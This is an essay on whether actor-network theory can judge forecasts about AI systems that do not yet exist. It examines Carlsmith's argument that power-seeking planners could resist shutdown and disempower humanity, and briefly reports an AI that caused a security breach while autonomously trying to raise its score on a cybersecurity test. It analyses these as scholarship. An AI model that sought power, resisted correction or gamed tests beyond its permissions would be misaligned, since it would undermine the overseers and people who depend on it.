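# Actor-network theory and AI systems that do not yet exist

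## What is following the actors, and which future AI systems are in question?

Actor-network theory is an approach in the social sciences that explains how things come about by tracing what people, machines, texts and other things do to one another. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law began it around 1980, in studies of science and technology. Researchers have since applied it to many other subjects, and *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020), edited by Anders Blok, Ignacio Farías and Celia Roberts, has chapters on parliaments, race, and the running of a Chilean hospital. The approach relies on observing what has already happened. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence, however, concerns systems that nobody has built, and it is unclear whether the theory can be used to assess predictions about them.

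The founders objected to two familiar ways of explaining a technology. Some scholars explained it by "society", saying that class interests, for example, or the culture of a profession had shaped a machine. Others explained it by "nature", saying that the machine spread because it worked. Latour (2005), in *Reassembling the Social*, rejected both. He argues that explaining a technology by "society" gets the explanation backwards. A historian might say that the British Empire stood behind Lord Kelvin's experiments with the telegraph. Latour replies that the undersea cables gave the Empire much of its reach and its speed of reaction, so the historian is using the Empire to explain one of the things that held it together. He is also suspicious of "nature". In his view, seventeenth-century thinkers devised both labels together, largely for the sake of argument, and anyone who uses them has divided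 the world in two before looking at how its parts connect.

Latour traces the real start of the approach to three studies from the 1980s: his own on Louis Pasteur's microbes, Callon's on scallop fishing in the bay of Saint-Brieuc, and Law's on Portuguese ships bound for India. All three researchers counted non-human things among the participants. Callon, for example, had to consider whether the scallops would attach themselves to the nets as well as what the fishermen and oceanographers wanted.

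### The speed bump

One example, the speed bump, covers the small basic vocabulary of actor-network theory. Latour used the example in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and again in 2005, when he placed the speed bump near a school.

An *actor* is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what something else does. Latour also uses the word "actant", borrowed from literary theory, for an actor that has not yet taken a definite shape. To find out whether something is an actor, the researcher compares what happens with it and without it. Drivers slow down on a street with a speed bump and speed up again if the council removes it, so the bump is an actor. The bump has no intentions, and Venturini (2023), in an essay on Latour and artificial intelligence, points out that being an actor does not make it a kind of person.

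A *trace* is an observable effect that shows an actor has acted, such as brake lights, a scraped undercarriage or lower readings on a speed gun. A *trial* is an encounter or test in which an actor shows what it can do or resist. A van hitting the speed bump at forty miles an hour is a trial for both the van's suspension and the concrete.

*Translation* is the work by which one actor gets others to serve its aims, changing both in the process. Latour observes that a driver who slows down for a warning sign is responding to something like a moral law, whereas a driver who slows down for a speed bump is protecting his car. The road authority, which wants children to be safe, gets slow traffic either way, but the bump translates its aim into the driver's concern for his suspension. The authority's own aim changes too, because the bump also slows ambulances.

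Latour included objects in sociology because they help social ties last. The primatologist Shirley Strum found that baboons have to work hard to maintain their social order, and Latour concludes that ties made only of social skills decay quickly and need constant repair. People hand part of that work over to walls, locks, lists and speed bumps, which keep working when no one is there.

"Follow the actors" is the rule for applying this vocabulary in research. The researcher records how the participants themselves define and connect things, and adds no hidden forces. If a pilgrim reports that the Virgin Mary called her to a monastery, Latour wants the researcher to avoid substituting "delusion" or "social pressure" for as long as possible, and to find out what the Virgin gets pilgrims to do. The rule allows many kinds of actor into an account, but it excludes any agency that makes no difference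 and leaves no trace.

### A method or a metaphysics

People have taken this in two ways. On the *method reading*, actor-network theory is a set of rules for describing, with no general claim about what exists. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, called it "a method and not a theory", and said it had been a crude way of learning from actors since his first paper with Callon in 1981. He compared it to perspective drawing, which teaches an artist how to draw a scene without determining whether the scene contains cubes or circles. But he wavered a little in the same paper, conceding that the sociologist Michael Lynch had a point in suggesting the name "actant-rhizome ontology" (an ontology is an account of what exists).

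On the *metaphysical reading*, the approach is a doctrine about what exists. In the encyclopedia entry *Latour, Bruno (1947–2022)*, Harman (2016) describes it as a flat ontology (here called *flat metaphysics*), which puts people, objects, concepts and fictional characters on the same footing. All are equally real, but they differ in strength. Neutrons, for example, have more and better allies vouching for them than Popeye does. Harman adds that, on this view, an actor has no unused powers behind what it actually does, a position called *actualism*.

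The two readings can differ about future AI systems. Suppose a sociologist studies an AI laboratory and writes nothing about the machines it may build in ten years' time. On the method reading, she stops where her records stop, and a computer scientist with other methods is free to continue. The metaphysical reading is harder to reconcile with forecasting. Most people think a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Fragility is a *disposition*, a tendency that a thing has even when it is not showing it. Someone who predicts that a machine would behave dangerously in certain conditions is also attributing a disposition to it. If, as on this reading, things have no unused powers, it is hard to see what would make such a prediction true. But if Popeye exists in some sense on this reading, a computer program that exists only as a plan presumably does too. So an unbuilt machine might exist in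 some sense and still lack the abilities that forecasters worry about.

### Prepared, announced and argued systems

"Future AI" is too broad a term here, because future systems differ in how much already exists on their behalf. A *prepared* system is one to which somebody has committed resources, such as Anthropic's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that the company has delayed that model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January. An *announced* system is one that an organisation has set as a dated goal, such as the automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to have by March 2028. An *argued* system is known only from an argument about what somebody could build, such as the power-seeking planners that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith described in 2021.

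These grades describe a system's status at a given time, and they can overlap. For example, if OpenAI's automated researcher outperformed the best human scientists, it would already meet one part of Carlsmith's definition.

### Carlsmith's argument

The argued grade needs a fuller introduction because it is the hardest for a theory that relies on traces. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent reasonably well what would follow from gaining or losing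 power over people. For Carlsmith, a system counts as a planner, whatever algorithm it uses, if it comes close enough to planning that describing it that way predicts its behaviour.

Carlsmith's central idea is that power is useful for almost any objective. A capable planner with a badly chosen objective would have a reason to acquire power and to stop people from taking it away, even if nobody had designed it to seek power. He contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, which does great damage but leaves wreckage that does not act to stop people from clearing it up.

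He broke the idea into six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. The percentages below are his original probabilities for the first five, as given in *AI probability trees*, a later summary of the report. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
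3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

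The first five figures multiply to a little over 5%, and the sixth step lowers the total only slightly. Carlsmith gave roughly 5% as his overall estimate in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the original number highly unstable and said he cared more about laying out the arguments so that others could dispute them. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

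That makes it an earlier forecast, and much has changed since. Carlsmith judged that AI in 2021 mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness, or both. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, did plan, but it modeled only the game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a security breach caused by an AI autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident is relevant to whether AI systems can plan and act outside a game, but much less relevant to step 5.

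Carlsmith's own position has also changed. According to *AI probability trees*, he no longer fully endorses the step-by-step figures. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining the company to help design the character of its Claude models. He also gave a double-digit probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He gave no date for this, so the estimate cannot simply replace the figure for 2070.

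### What is there to follow?

Step 3 shows the difficulty for actor-network theory. It concerns what systems would do on inputs they have not yet received, and when Carlsmith wrote it, the systems did not exist either. A speed bump that the council has approved but not built has not slowed any traffic, but an engineer can predict its effect fairly well from existing bumps. Carlsmith had no similar cases to draw on, so he had to argue from what planning and power are like in general, with human beings as his main example of what intelligent agents can do to their surroundings.

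Latour asks researchers to follow actors by their traces and to leave out any agency that has none. Forecasters describe future AI systems that have left no traces, so it is unclear what researchers could follow.

There is plenty of material around a forecast, including Carlsmith's report, the people who argue over it, the companies that hire them and the training runs those companies start or postpone. These are all traces of people, organisations and machines that already exist, not of the future system whose conduct is in dispute. The distinction is less clear for a prepared system, because some of the hardware and staff that will go into it may already be in place.

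Declining to forecast does not avoid the problem. Carlsmith accepts that thinking decades ahead is notoriously difficult, but notes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. A laboratory that begins a training run has made such a bet, and so has a government that decides not to intervene.

Someone who brings actor-network theory to a forecast like Carlsmith's could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

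- **The theory cannot support the forecast.** Following actors yields no evidence about how an unbuilt system would behave. If this is right, Carlsmith's 10% has to rest on something else, such as economics, computer science or philosophical argument. It may still be a reasonable number.
- **The theory can describe what the forecast does.** A researcher can record who takes it up, what they change because of it, and how its wording shifts as it travels. She can do this equally well for a forecast that turns out to be right and for one that turns out to be wrong.
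- **The theory shows the forecast to be false.** This is a claim about the machines themselves, and a lack of traces is not enough to establish it. Venturini comes close to making it when he argues, from the long history of people and technologies growing more dependent on one another, that the creature which escapes its creator has only ever been a myth. To reach that conclusion about AI he needs a premise about machines still to come, in addition to the record of past ones.

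## Does the demand for observable traces rule out talk of the future?

A sociologist who refuses to discuss unbuilt machines can cite Latour. In *Reassembling the Social*, he uses "agency" to mean whatever makes someone or something act. He says that anyone who names an agency must give an account of what it did and make reasonably clear which trials produced which observable traces. If it changes nothing, leaves no trace and appears in no account, he does not count it as an agency. The power-seeking planners that Carlsmith described in 2021 had undergone no trials, so they seem to fail this requirement. Whether they do depends on what Latour wanted to exclude.

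### The trace rule

Latour reduces an account of agency to a formula in which something turns As into Bs through trials with Cs. Suppose a sociologist writes that a hospital's new chatbot discourages junior doctors from asking senior ones for advice. She would need to know how often the juniors asked before the chatbot arrived and how often they ask now. She would also need cases where the chatbot made the difference, such as nights when the system was down and the juniors went back to phoning senior doctors. Without any of this evidence, she has to drop the chatbot from her account or keep looking.

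The evidence can be slight. In Latour's example from *Hamlet*, the prince detects Polonius behind the curtain only because he hears what he takes for a rat. Later in the book, Latour stages a conversation between a professor, who speaks for him, and a doctoral student struggling to apply actor-network theory to a company. When the student asks about invisible entities that act in hidden ways, the professor replies that anything that acts leaves some trace, and that the proof may be indirect or far-fetched as long as there is some. For example, people in quarantine during the SARS outbreak could not see the virus that was keeping them from their families, but epidemiologists and virologists had revealed its existence.

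The professor tells the student to say nothing when there is no proof of any kind. He compares the researcher to a sixteenth-century mapmaker who has no reports from a distant country because no one went there or no one came back. The mapmaker should leave the space blank.

This comparison is awkward to use against forecasters. The mapmaker left a blank because he did not know the country that was there, and he did not show that there was only sea. Likewise, a sociologist who leaves future AI out of her account has not shown that it will be harmless.

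Latour aimed the rule at fellow sociologists who explain events by social forces working behind people's backs. His typical offender admits that nobody has mentioned the hidden actor and that he has no proof, but insists it is there. Latour calls this conspiracy theory. Carlsmith, by contrast, made a conditional claim about what certain systems would do if people built them, and he said openly that nobody had built them as of 2021. He breaks the rule only if it covers things that might act later, as well as things that somebody supposes are acting now. The rule's wording does not settle whether it does, because Latour has in mind a researcher reporting on a state of affairs that she can go and study.

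### Does a ban on predictions follow?

In the book, Latour explicitly tells readers to add no hidden forces and to let the actors define their own world. Readers can easily conclude that he also forbids predictions, but he doesn't say so outright, and such a ban is hard to derive from the two instructions he does give.

Many predictions do not rely on hidden forces, so the ban on such forces does not rule out all talk of the future. An engineer who predicts the effect of an unbuilt speed bump from the effects of existing ones has not invented a hidden force, though she may be wrong, perhaps because this street is steeper.

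Latour also allows some appeals to hidden causes. He defends natural scientists who invoke invisible entities, because they do it to account for the trickiest details of their evidence. He adds that sociologists need not avoid hidden variables forever. But he objects that social explanations have become too easy to give. He compares them to a sealed electronic appliance that nobody can inspect or repair, and he wants a stricter standard for using them.

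Some writers on AI risk would have trouble meeting that demand. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis and Clemens Ackerl reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims that often lacked support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A follower of Latour could fairly ask where the growth curve comes from and what happens to the tipping point if an assumption changes. But a forecaster can answer such questions without giving up the forecast.

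The rule about letting actors define their world, by contrast, supports including talk of the future. Latour compares the sociologist to a cartographer who has been trying to fit explorers' reports into regular shapes, such as round bays and triangular capes. She does better to plot each reported point on an empty grid and accept a crooked coastline. People who work on AI make forecasts all the time, so a researcher who studied them but left out the forecasts would repeat the cartographer's mistake. She also has to resist explaining the forecasts away. If the pilgrim at the monastery deserves a patient hearing, so does an engineer who says that she changed jobs because of a machine that does not exist yet.

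This does give the researcher some reason not to make her own predictions. If the engineers are still arguing about whether a planned system will be dangerous, a sociologist who announces the answer has settled their dispute for them, and Latour tells her to leave that to the actors. But he is mainly prescribing an order of work. Social scientists may propose a different picture of the world from that of the people they study, as long as they engage with that picture first. He also counts social scientists among the participants, since their statistics and reports help to make the groups they write about. A sociologist who made a forecast after long fieldwork in an AI laboratory would be joining the dispute. She could do this without breaking with her method, but her forecast would have no special authority because of it.

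### Describing without explaining

Latour comes closer to excluding prediction when he tells researchers to describe rather than explain. The student in the dialogue has a supervisor who wants his case studies to yield useful generalizations, but the professor tells him to keep describing. The professor thinks that people who add an explanation to a description are usually adding another actor to give the others the energy to act. The new actor belongs in the description if it makes a difference, and the student should discard it if it doesn't. A description that still needs an explanation is therefore a bad one. Latour allows an exception for fairly stable situations, in which some participants do behave in a fully determined way.

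Forecasters depend on generalizing. An engineer with readings from twenty streets concludes that drivers slow down to protect their cars, assumes that drivers on the twenty-first street care about their cars too, and predicts what they will do. A researcher who declines to generalize cannot make that prediction, however well they describe the twenty streets.

The professor answers that the actors generalize for themselves. They compare cases, draw up typologies, and design standards. The researcher should describe them doing so. This division of labor is reasonable, but it leaves the researcher dependent on other people for any forecast. She has to take the general premise from the engineers, an economist or a philosopher, and then decide whether to believe it. By following the actors, she can learn how they arrived at the premise and who relies on it. That may help her judge it, but she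 will also need some knowledge of engineering or economics. In this limited sense, the theory cannot support a forecast.

The student tries again with an example from physics. If he knows Galileo's law, he says, he can tell what any particular pendulum will do, apart from small perturbations, without looking at it. He would like a framework like that for his company. The professor doubts that anyone could find such a law for a company, or that it would be desirable. If the law already contained everything the company was going to do, the people in it would merely be passing on a force, and the student would have wasted his time doing fieldwork among them.

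The doubt about finding a law is plausible for companies. The point about wasted fieldwork is much weaker, since a law can be true even if it disappoints the sociologist. Neither argument seriously weakens the case of a forecaster who deals in probabilities. Carlsmith, for example, gave his fourth step a probability of 65%, which left a 35% chance that things would go otherwise.

The professor's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of participant. An *intermediary* passes on a cause unchanged, so its output can be predicted fairly well from its input. A *mediator* changes whatever passes through it. Latour holds that when mediators are involved, nobody can deduce the effects from the causes, which only provide occasions and precedents. For example, puppeteers report that their puppets suggest movements to them that they would never have thought of, even though puppets look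 like the extreme case of obedience.

Latour prefers to picture the world as chains of mediators. Anyone who shares this picture should distrust long chains of prediction, including Carlsmith's six steps, but should be equally suspicious of reassuring forecasts. An official who expects the next generation of AI systems to do what their designers intend is treating the machines as intermediaries. Someone who believes in mediators should expect surprises such as power-seeking that nobody designed.

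### New things and future things

Two passages in the book seem to leave more room for the future. In one, Latour recommends actor-network theory for situations where innovations proliferate and people are unsure who or what belongs to a group. He is content with ordinary sociology for settled matters, and thinks it would be silly to avoid convenient words like "IBM" or "France". Like physics before relativity, he says, ordinary sociology works well enough when things change slowly. But it works badly for participants who are not yet a recognized part of society, and AI seems to be a clear example.

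However, Latour's "not yet" refers only to things that have already arrived but have no settled place. One of his cases is the AIDS patients who organized themselves and made a retrovirus a political issue. The patients and the virus already existed, but the association between them was new. The passage would apply to a model that a company released last month and that teachers, lawyers and programmers are still quarreling about, but not to a model that nobody has begun to train.

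Prepared systems, to which somebody has already committed resources, fall in between. Latour observes that groups leave many more traces while they are forming than when they are established. A company preparing a training run has to sign contracts, hire people and argue about safety tests, and it may postpone the start. A researcher could follow all this more easily than the routine running of a ten-year-old data center. She would learn a great deal about the preparations, but she would not learn from them how the finished model will behave.

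The other passage lists five occasions on which researchers can see what objects do. Latour thinks they need such occasions because people stop noticing objects that work well. The first is innovation, since objects in workshops and laboratories constantly turn up in meetings, plans, sketches and trials. The second is distance, as when an archaeologist, or a beginner with a user's manual, puzzles over something its regular users take for granted. The third is an accident, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Fourth, historians can use archives to go back to the time when a device was new. Fifth, when everything else has failed, researchers can turn to fiction, in which Latour includes counterfactual history and thought experiments.

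The mention of plans and sketches is useful because a plan can exist for years before the machine does. Latour had already written a book about Aramis, an automated transit system that never went into service. He recommends fiction as a way to loosen up "the solid objects of today" until their connections with people make sense. Forecasters also rely on imagined cases, but Latour's researcher imagines something in order to understand an object that already exists. He suggests, for example, that anyone who doubts the influence of a television remote control should throw it away and see how long they go on walking to and from the set. A viewer who only imagined doing this would still be learning about the remote control she already has.

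Latour also values fiction because it gets sociologists used to a wider range of agents. In a fable, a magic wand, a dwarf or a thought in a fairy's mind can all play the same role. Latour calls the shape a writer gives an agent its *figuration*. He finds the same variety in politics, where one commentator blames "imperialism" for a decision and another blames two dozen officials. Similarly, in AI forecasts, "the AI takes over the data center" and "the company loses control of its product" may be two figurations of one predicted event. Readers can compare them to see which participants each version leaves out, but not to judge how likely the event is.

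Still, anyone who permits thought experiments permits claims that go beyond the record. Suppose someone says that drivers would speed up if the council removed a speed bump. The council may never remove it, so its removal may never leave any traces. People believe her because of other evidence, such as the speeds on that street before the council built the bump. If she says that drivers on another street would slow down if the council built one there, she is making the same sort of claim on the same sort of evidence. It would be odd to allow the first claim and forbid the second merely because the first concerns a bump that already exists.

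The cases differ mainly in how much relevant evidence there is. There is plenty for a planned speed bump, and there was almost none for Carlsmith's planners. A company's next AI model falls in between because it has predecessors, though they may not resemble it closely enough to be useful evidence.

Designers sometimes avoid this problem by building the thing they are speculating about. The handbook that Blok and Farías edited with Celia Roberts has a chapter by Alex Wilkie on how well actor-network theory equips designers for speculation. The chapter's illustrations show the Energy Babble, a device that comes with a manual and a quick start guide. Once people have a device like this in their homes or offices, researchers can follow it in the usual way, but they still have to infer anything they say about later devices.

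### Causes that nobody has recorded

Latour mentions leaving no trace and entering no account together, but something can leave traces without entering an account. People who live by a river may find dead fish for months before anyone tests the water. During that time the pollutant leaves traces but appears in no one's account, though someone who sees the fish might guess that it is there. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce called this kind of reasoning *abduction*, which means inferring a cause that would explain a puzzling fact.

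In *What Is an Environmental Problem?*, Andrew Barry (2021) uses Peirce to examine the strengths and limits of actor-network theory's reliance on observation. He points out that emerging environmental problems often lead people to infer hidden causes, which may or may not be the real ones. This is a difficulty for the trace rule because records are uneven. Companies and governments decide where to put the sensors, so a researcher who waits for documented traces will tend to doubt the existence of whatever nobody has paid to measure.

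Latour has a partial answer, since he accepts indirect proof such as dead fish. But he criticizes people who suspect a hidden cause before they can prove it, and if nobody suspected a pollutant, nobody would test the water. Scholars in the field know about this problem, and the handbook from Blok and Farías also has a chapter by Kregg Hetherington on how the theory can trace slow-moving environmental harms as they become political disruptions.

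Barry's argument allows more appeal to hidden causes, but only to causes of something that has already happened. If a deployed AI system kept making the same odd mistake, a researcher could use abduction to infer a tendency that its developers had not recorded. She cannot do this with an unbuilt system, because it has had no effects to reason back from. A forecaster has to reason from a supposed cause to its effects, and needs some grounds for thinking that the cause will operate.

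### Can a machine seek power?

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, discusses Carlsmith's subject, power-seeking, in Latour's terms. It builds on a passage where Latour says there are many shades between fully causing an action and playing no part in it. Things might, for example, authorize, allow, encourage, suggest, influence, block or forbid it. The article proposes that nonhuman actors can also *seek*. It aims to move the idea of power-seeking away from apocalyptic talk about future risks and towards a more everyday account that covers chatbots.

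The new verb, "seek", is harder to apply than the old ones. A researcher can establish that a locked door blocks people by unlocking it and watching them walk through. But seeking involves something the actor does not yet have, and a chatbot's gaining access to a file does not by itself show that it was seeking access. The researcher would have to vary the circumstances. She might close the usual route and see whether the system finds another, or hand over the file at the start and see whether the attempts stop. These trials leave traces, so with the extra work she could add "seek" to the list for existing systems without crediting them with desires. Carlsmith's predictive test for planning does not require crediting them with desires either.

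Adding a word to a researcher's vocabulary achieves much less for future systems. Even if many trials showed that today's chatbots seek something, she would need a further premise to say the same of later systems, and the new word does not provide it. She might not notice that the premise was missing, because she would use the term "power-seeking" for both.

The term "power-seeking" could also change its meaning. Suppose someone counted a chatbot as seeking power whenever it kept people talking and so increased its maker's influence. Power-seeking would then be common and fairly undramatic. But this behavior has little to do with whether a highly capable planner would resist being shut down, so even many examples of it would hardly change how plausible Carlsmith's fourth step is.

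Forecasters can offer Carlsmith's premise that power is useful for almost any objective, a version of what philosophers call the *instrumental convergence thesis*. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one that is strong enough.

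The strength of the thesis matters because, in its weak form, it means only that power would be useful to most agents. More money would be useful to most people, but very few of them rob banks to get it. To conclude that AI would disempower humanity, a forecaster has to show that a system would seek power on an enormous scale and despite human resistance, even when it might have easier ways to achieve its goals. If Thorstad is right, nobody has shown this yet, and the forecast has less support than its defenders think, although it could still be true. Thorstad reached this view by examining the arguments for the thesis, and a sociologist who had traced everyone involved in the debate would still have to do the same.

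## How did actor-network studies treat machines that had not been built?

Two well-known actor-network studies concern machines that never went into regular service. Callon studied an electric car that French engineers planned in the early 1970s, and Latour studied Aramis, an automated transit system for Paris. Both used the many traces that the planners left, since an unfinished machine leaves few of its own. Their studies show how the approach handles the future in practice and whether it has ever helped anyone predict an outcome.

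### The electric car

Callon trained as an engineer before he joined the Centre for the Sociology of Innovation in Paris in the late 1960s. He wrote about the electric car several times, including in *The Sociology of an Actor-Network* (1986). In *Society in the Making* (1987), he used the case to argue that sociologists could learn from engineers how to study society. He had interviewed the people involved in the project and read the archives of the ministries that had paid for it.

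The engineers worked for Électricité de France (EDF), then the country's public electricity monopoly. Their technical papers and applications for government money described the future of French society as well as the car. They argued that France was leaving the industrial age, to which the internal combustion engine belonged, and that new social movements were turning against pollution, noise and the use of cars to show off. An electric car would perform less well, but the engineers presented this as part of its appeal, since a modest car would simply be a useful object.

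They also had a technical timetable, in which improved lead batteries would first power public transport. Better batteries and fuel cells, which generate electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen, would then take private cars up to 90 kilometers an hour. EDF expected cheap, powerful fuel cells by the end of the 1980s, which depended on finding a good catalyst to speed up the reaction inside the cell. Platinum was too expensive, and the cheaper catalysts chemists had found were poisonous.

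EDF's plan for the electric vehicle gave everyone a role. Renault, which hoped to become Europe's largest carmaker again, would assemble the chassis and make the bodies. The Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE), an electrical engineering firm, would develop the motor and batteries. Ministries would subsidize towns interested in electric vehicles and set limits on noise. Consumers would stop treating cars as status symbols. Callon lists the catalysts and electrons alongside Renault and the consumers because the plan needed all of them and could fail if a catalyst became contaminated, just as it could if a carmaker refused to cooperate.

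For about three years nobody challenged the forecast, and it affected how Renault, a large manufacturer, spent its money even though the car did not yet exist. Renault's engineers knew little about electrochemistry, so the company signed contracts with specialist laboratories and worked hard on the electric car. At first the laboratories confirmed EDF's optimism, and a sudden rise in oil prices made ordinary cars more expensive to run.

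Then the cheap catalysts became contaminated so quickly that the fuel cells were unusable. EDF's engineers conceded that a battery good enough for the average driver might remain too expensive for a long time.

Renault's engineers now attacked the alternatives. EDF had praised a zinc-air battery, but the engineers showed that only a handful of researchers at CGE were promoting it, and that those researchers weren't sure it was realistic. Drivers would also have to replace the used electrolyte periodically, which would require service stations all over France. The engineers asked which company would dare to take on the oil industry by running them.

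They also had a rival forecast. They thought people who complained about cars were annoyed by a sluggish car industry and poor public transport, not asking for a new kind of society. Manufacturers could reduce pollution, and towns could buy better buses. The protest movements had quieted down, and with a recession coming, people were talking about rebuilding industry rather than abandoning it. Within a few months hardly anyone believed in the electric car, and Renault later made gasoline cars that polluted less and used less fuel.

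### Engineers as sociologists

Callon noticed that EDF and Renault had repeated an argument between two leading French sociologists. EDF's engineers reasoned much like Alain Touraine, and Renault's much like Pierre Bourdieu. Touraine held that the main conflict in Western societies was now between the large organizations that controlled technology and the consumers whose needs they shaped, rather than between workers and owners. If he was right, the traditional car would decline along with the industrial society it stood for. Bourdieu held that people use the things they buy to compete for status. On his account, the car was such an important status symbol that it was very unlikely to become a plain, useful object, and a sensible manufacturer would improve it gradually and offer more variety.

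Callon therefore called the engineers "engineer-sociologists". Unlike the two professors, who could go on disagreeing indefinitely, the engineers would have their dispute settled by which of the two cars won the market. Callon suggested that sociologists follow such engineers and judge the theories of society built into their machines by whether the machines succeed or fail.

The electric car gives little support to this test, for a reason Callon himself gives. He says Bourdieu's theory did better by pure luck, because it left out the catalysts as completely as Touraine's did. A cheap substitute for platinum might have vindicated Touraine. If so, the market did not really test either theory. French drivers never had the chance to refuse a cheap, slow, reliable electric car, because EDF could not make one. The car's failure is therefore good evidence about the catalysts but much weaker evidence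 about what drivers wanted.

Callon's explanation of why such plans go wrong is more useful to a forecaster. Planners have to simplify. EDF treated a town as a council that wanted clean transport, and a fuel cell as a device with a few known properties. Both depend on many other people and things, such as the voters who keep the council in office, or the catalysts and ions in the cell. Callon says nobody can see or know these participants until a dispute or a breakdown exposes them.

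His own story includes an exception that weakens this as a reason to distrust any forecast about a new machine. Without waiting for a breakdown, Renault's engineers worked out from how the zinc-air battery operates that it needed a national network of service stations, which no one had yet built. Ordinary technical reasoning can expose some of what a plan leaves out, though it did not expose the problem with the catalysts in time for EDF.

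### Aramis

Latour's case lasted longer. French engineers and officials pursued Aramis from 1969 to 1987, through four phases of increasing scale and cost. *Aramis, or, The love of technology* (Latour, 1996), first published in French in 1992, presents the project as a detective story in which a sociology professor called Norbert and a young engineer try to find out who killed it. The two characters are fictional, but the documents and interviews are real.

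Aramis was supposed to combine the private car with the train. *X-morphising* (Laurier and Philo, 1999), a long review of the book, describes the design. Small cars would run on a track and take passengers from small stations to the stations they had chosen. Cars going the same way would travel close together like a train, but with no mechanical link, using electronic, optical and acoustic signals to keep their distance. The design also called for onboard computers, a new type of electric motor and a new track layout at stations.

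Latour calls a technological project a fiction at the outset, because the machine cannot exist while it is still a project. Engineers, like novelists, invent things, situations and characters, but, as Laurier and Philo explain, an engineer's invention may one day be built. Latour thinks that starting as a fiction makes a machine easier to study than a scientific fact. People tend to assume that a fact was there before scientists found it, but no one assumes this about a train.

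"Fiction" here describes a project's status at a particular time and does not imply that the project is impossible or that its supporters are fooling themselves. VAL, the automatic metro in Lille, was also a fiction in this sense until engineers built it. Calling a future AI system a fiction in Latour's sense is therefore not a prediction about whether it will exist.

### Giving the machine a voice

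Aramis speaks in parts of the book, where it complains, argues and, near the end, accuses the people who abandoned it. MIT Technology Review's *A Journey More Important than its Destination* quotes one of Aramis's questions: "If I have been badly conceived, why not conceive me again". Latour is openly using prosopopoeia, an old literary device in which a writer gives speech to something that cannot talk.

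Latour has Aramis speak partly to show that it consisted largely of what other people wanted from it. In one passage, Aramis defines a self as the point where all the acts done in its name intersect, and wonders whether that point is full or empty. Latour also wants to unsettle readers who think it is improper to describe machines in human terms. He argues that people always describe one thing in terms borrowed from another. They call a computer friendly, but they also call a whale an automaton, and he sees no reason to regard only the first as a projection.

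Laurier and Philo admire the experiment but are not fully convinced. They worry that Latour makes machines seem more like people partly by making people seem more like machines. They find his engineers and politicians oddly cold and calculating, while he has Aramis mourn, plead and rage. They also wonder whether software printouts, motor readings and safety tests would have worked better as the machine's messages.

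Their question matters for the study of unbuilt machines because Latour wrote the speeches himself, after the project had ended, so they are not evidence of how Aramis would have behaved. They are useful for showing what various people expected of it.

In one scene, though, speaking as the machine does help with the engineering. Norbert and the student are reading the specifications for the last phase, which tested the technology at an experimental center. The student, speaking as one of the cars, says that it is moving too fast for the central computer to send it enough information in time, so it has to drive itself. Each car must track its speed and position, monitor the cars ahead, check whether the data it receives are reliable, and stop if they are not.

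This is an inference from speeds and delays to something that a car that did not yet fully exist would need to be able to do. The reasoning would have worked without the first person, and it does not establish that the finished cars would have had the ability. Similarly, the shock absorbers had to suit both how accurately the system could determine the cars' speeds and positions and how large a bump passengers could stand. Engineers could calculate those requirements in advance, but they needed trials to learn whether a car would meet them.

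### Why Aramis died

Latour rejects the explanations his interviewees found easiest to give, such as that Aramis was unprofitable or politically unacceptable. He thinks these explain little because they fit almost any project. He also rejects the idea that Aramis had a fatal flaw from the start, since this makes twenty years of work look like a long wait for an inevitable result.

Latour's own answer is that supporters of Aramis treated it as a finished idea that only needed to be carried out, when they should have compromised more and kept changing it to hold on to its passengers, funding, software and Communist transport minister. In an article on the case, Latour (1994) counted twenty different versions of Aramis that the groups involved were trying to build at the same time. The book's title comes from his further claim that people did not love the machine enough, meaning that they lacked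 the care and persistence to keep the project going when others turned it down.

The student in the book prefers an engineering explanation, that the design was too difficult, and this has some merit. In the article, Latour himself says that the groups could not agree partly because the technical problems were so hard that nobody stayed interested long enough to solve them. The same companies, engineers and officials successfully developed VAL during the same period, which suggests that they were not incompetent. But Laurier and Philo describe VAL as a pared-down Aramis. VAL's success could mean that its backers were better at compromise, or simply that it was easier to build.

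Love is particularly hard to test as an explanation, because an observer can say that people loved a project enough if it survived and too little if it failed. To be informative, the claim would need a measure of love taken before the outcome, such as how many times a team had revised its design to win over an opponent. Laurier and Philo raise a related concern about the whole book. They argue that Latour arranges his evidence so skillfully that readers struggle to interpret it in any way but his.

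### Arriving early

In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) advises researchers to begin with science and technology in the making, rather than study them only once they are finished. Researchers should arrive before people have turned a fact or a machine into a *black box*, something they can use without knowing what goes on inside it.

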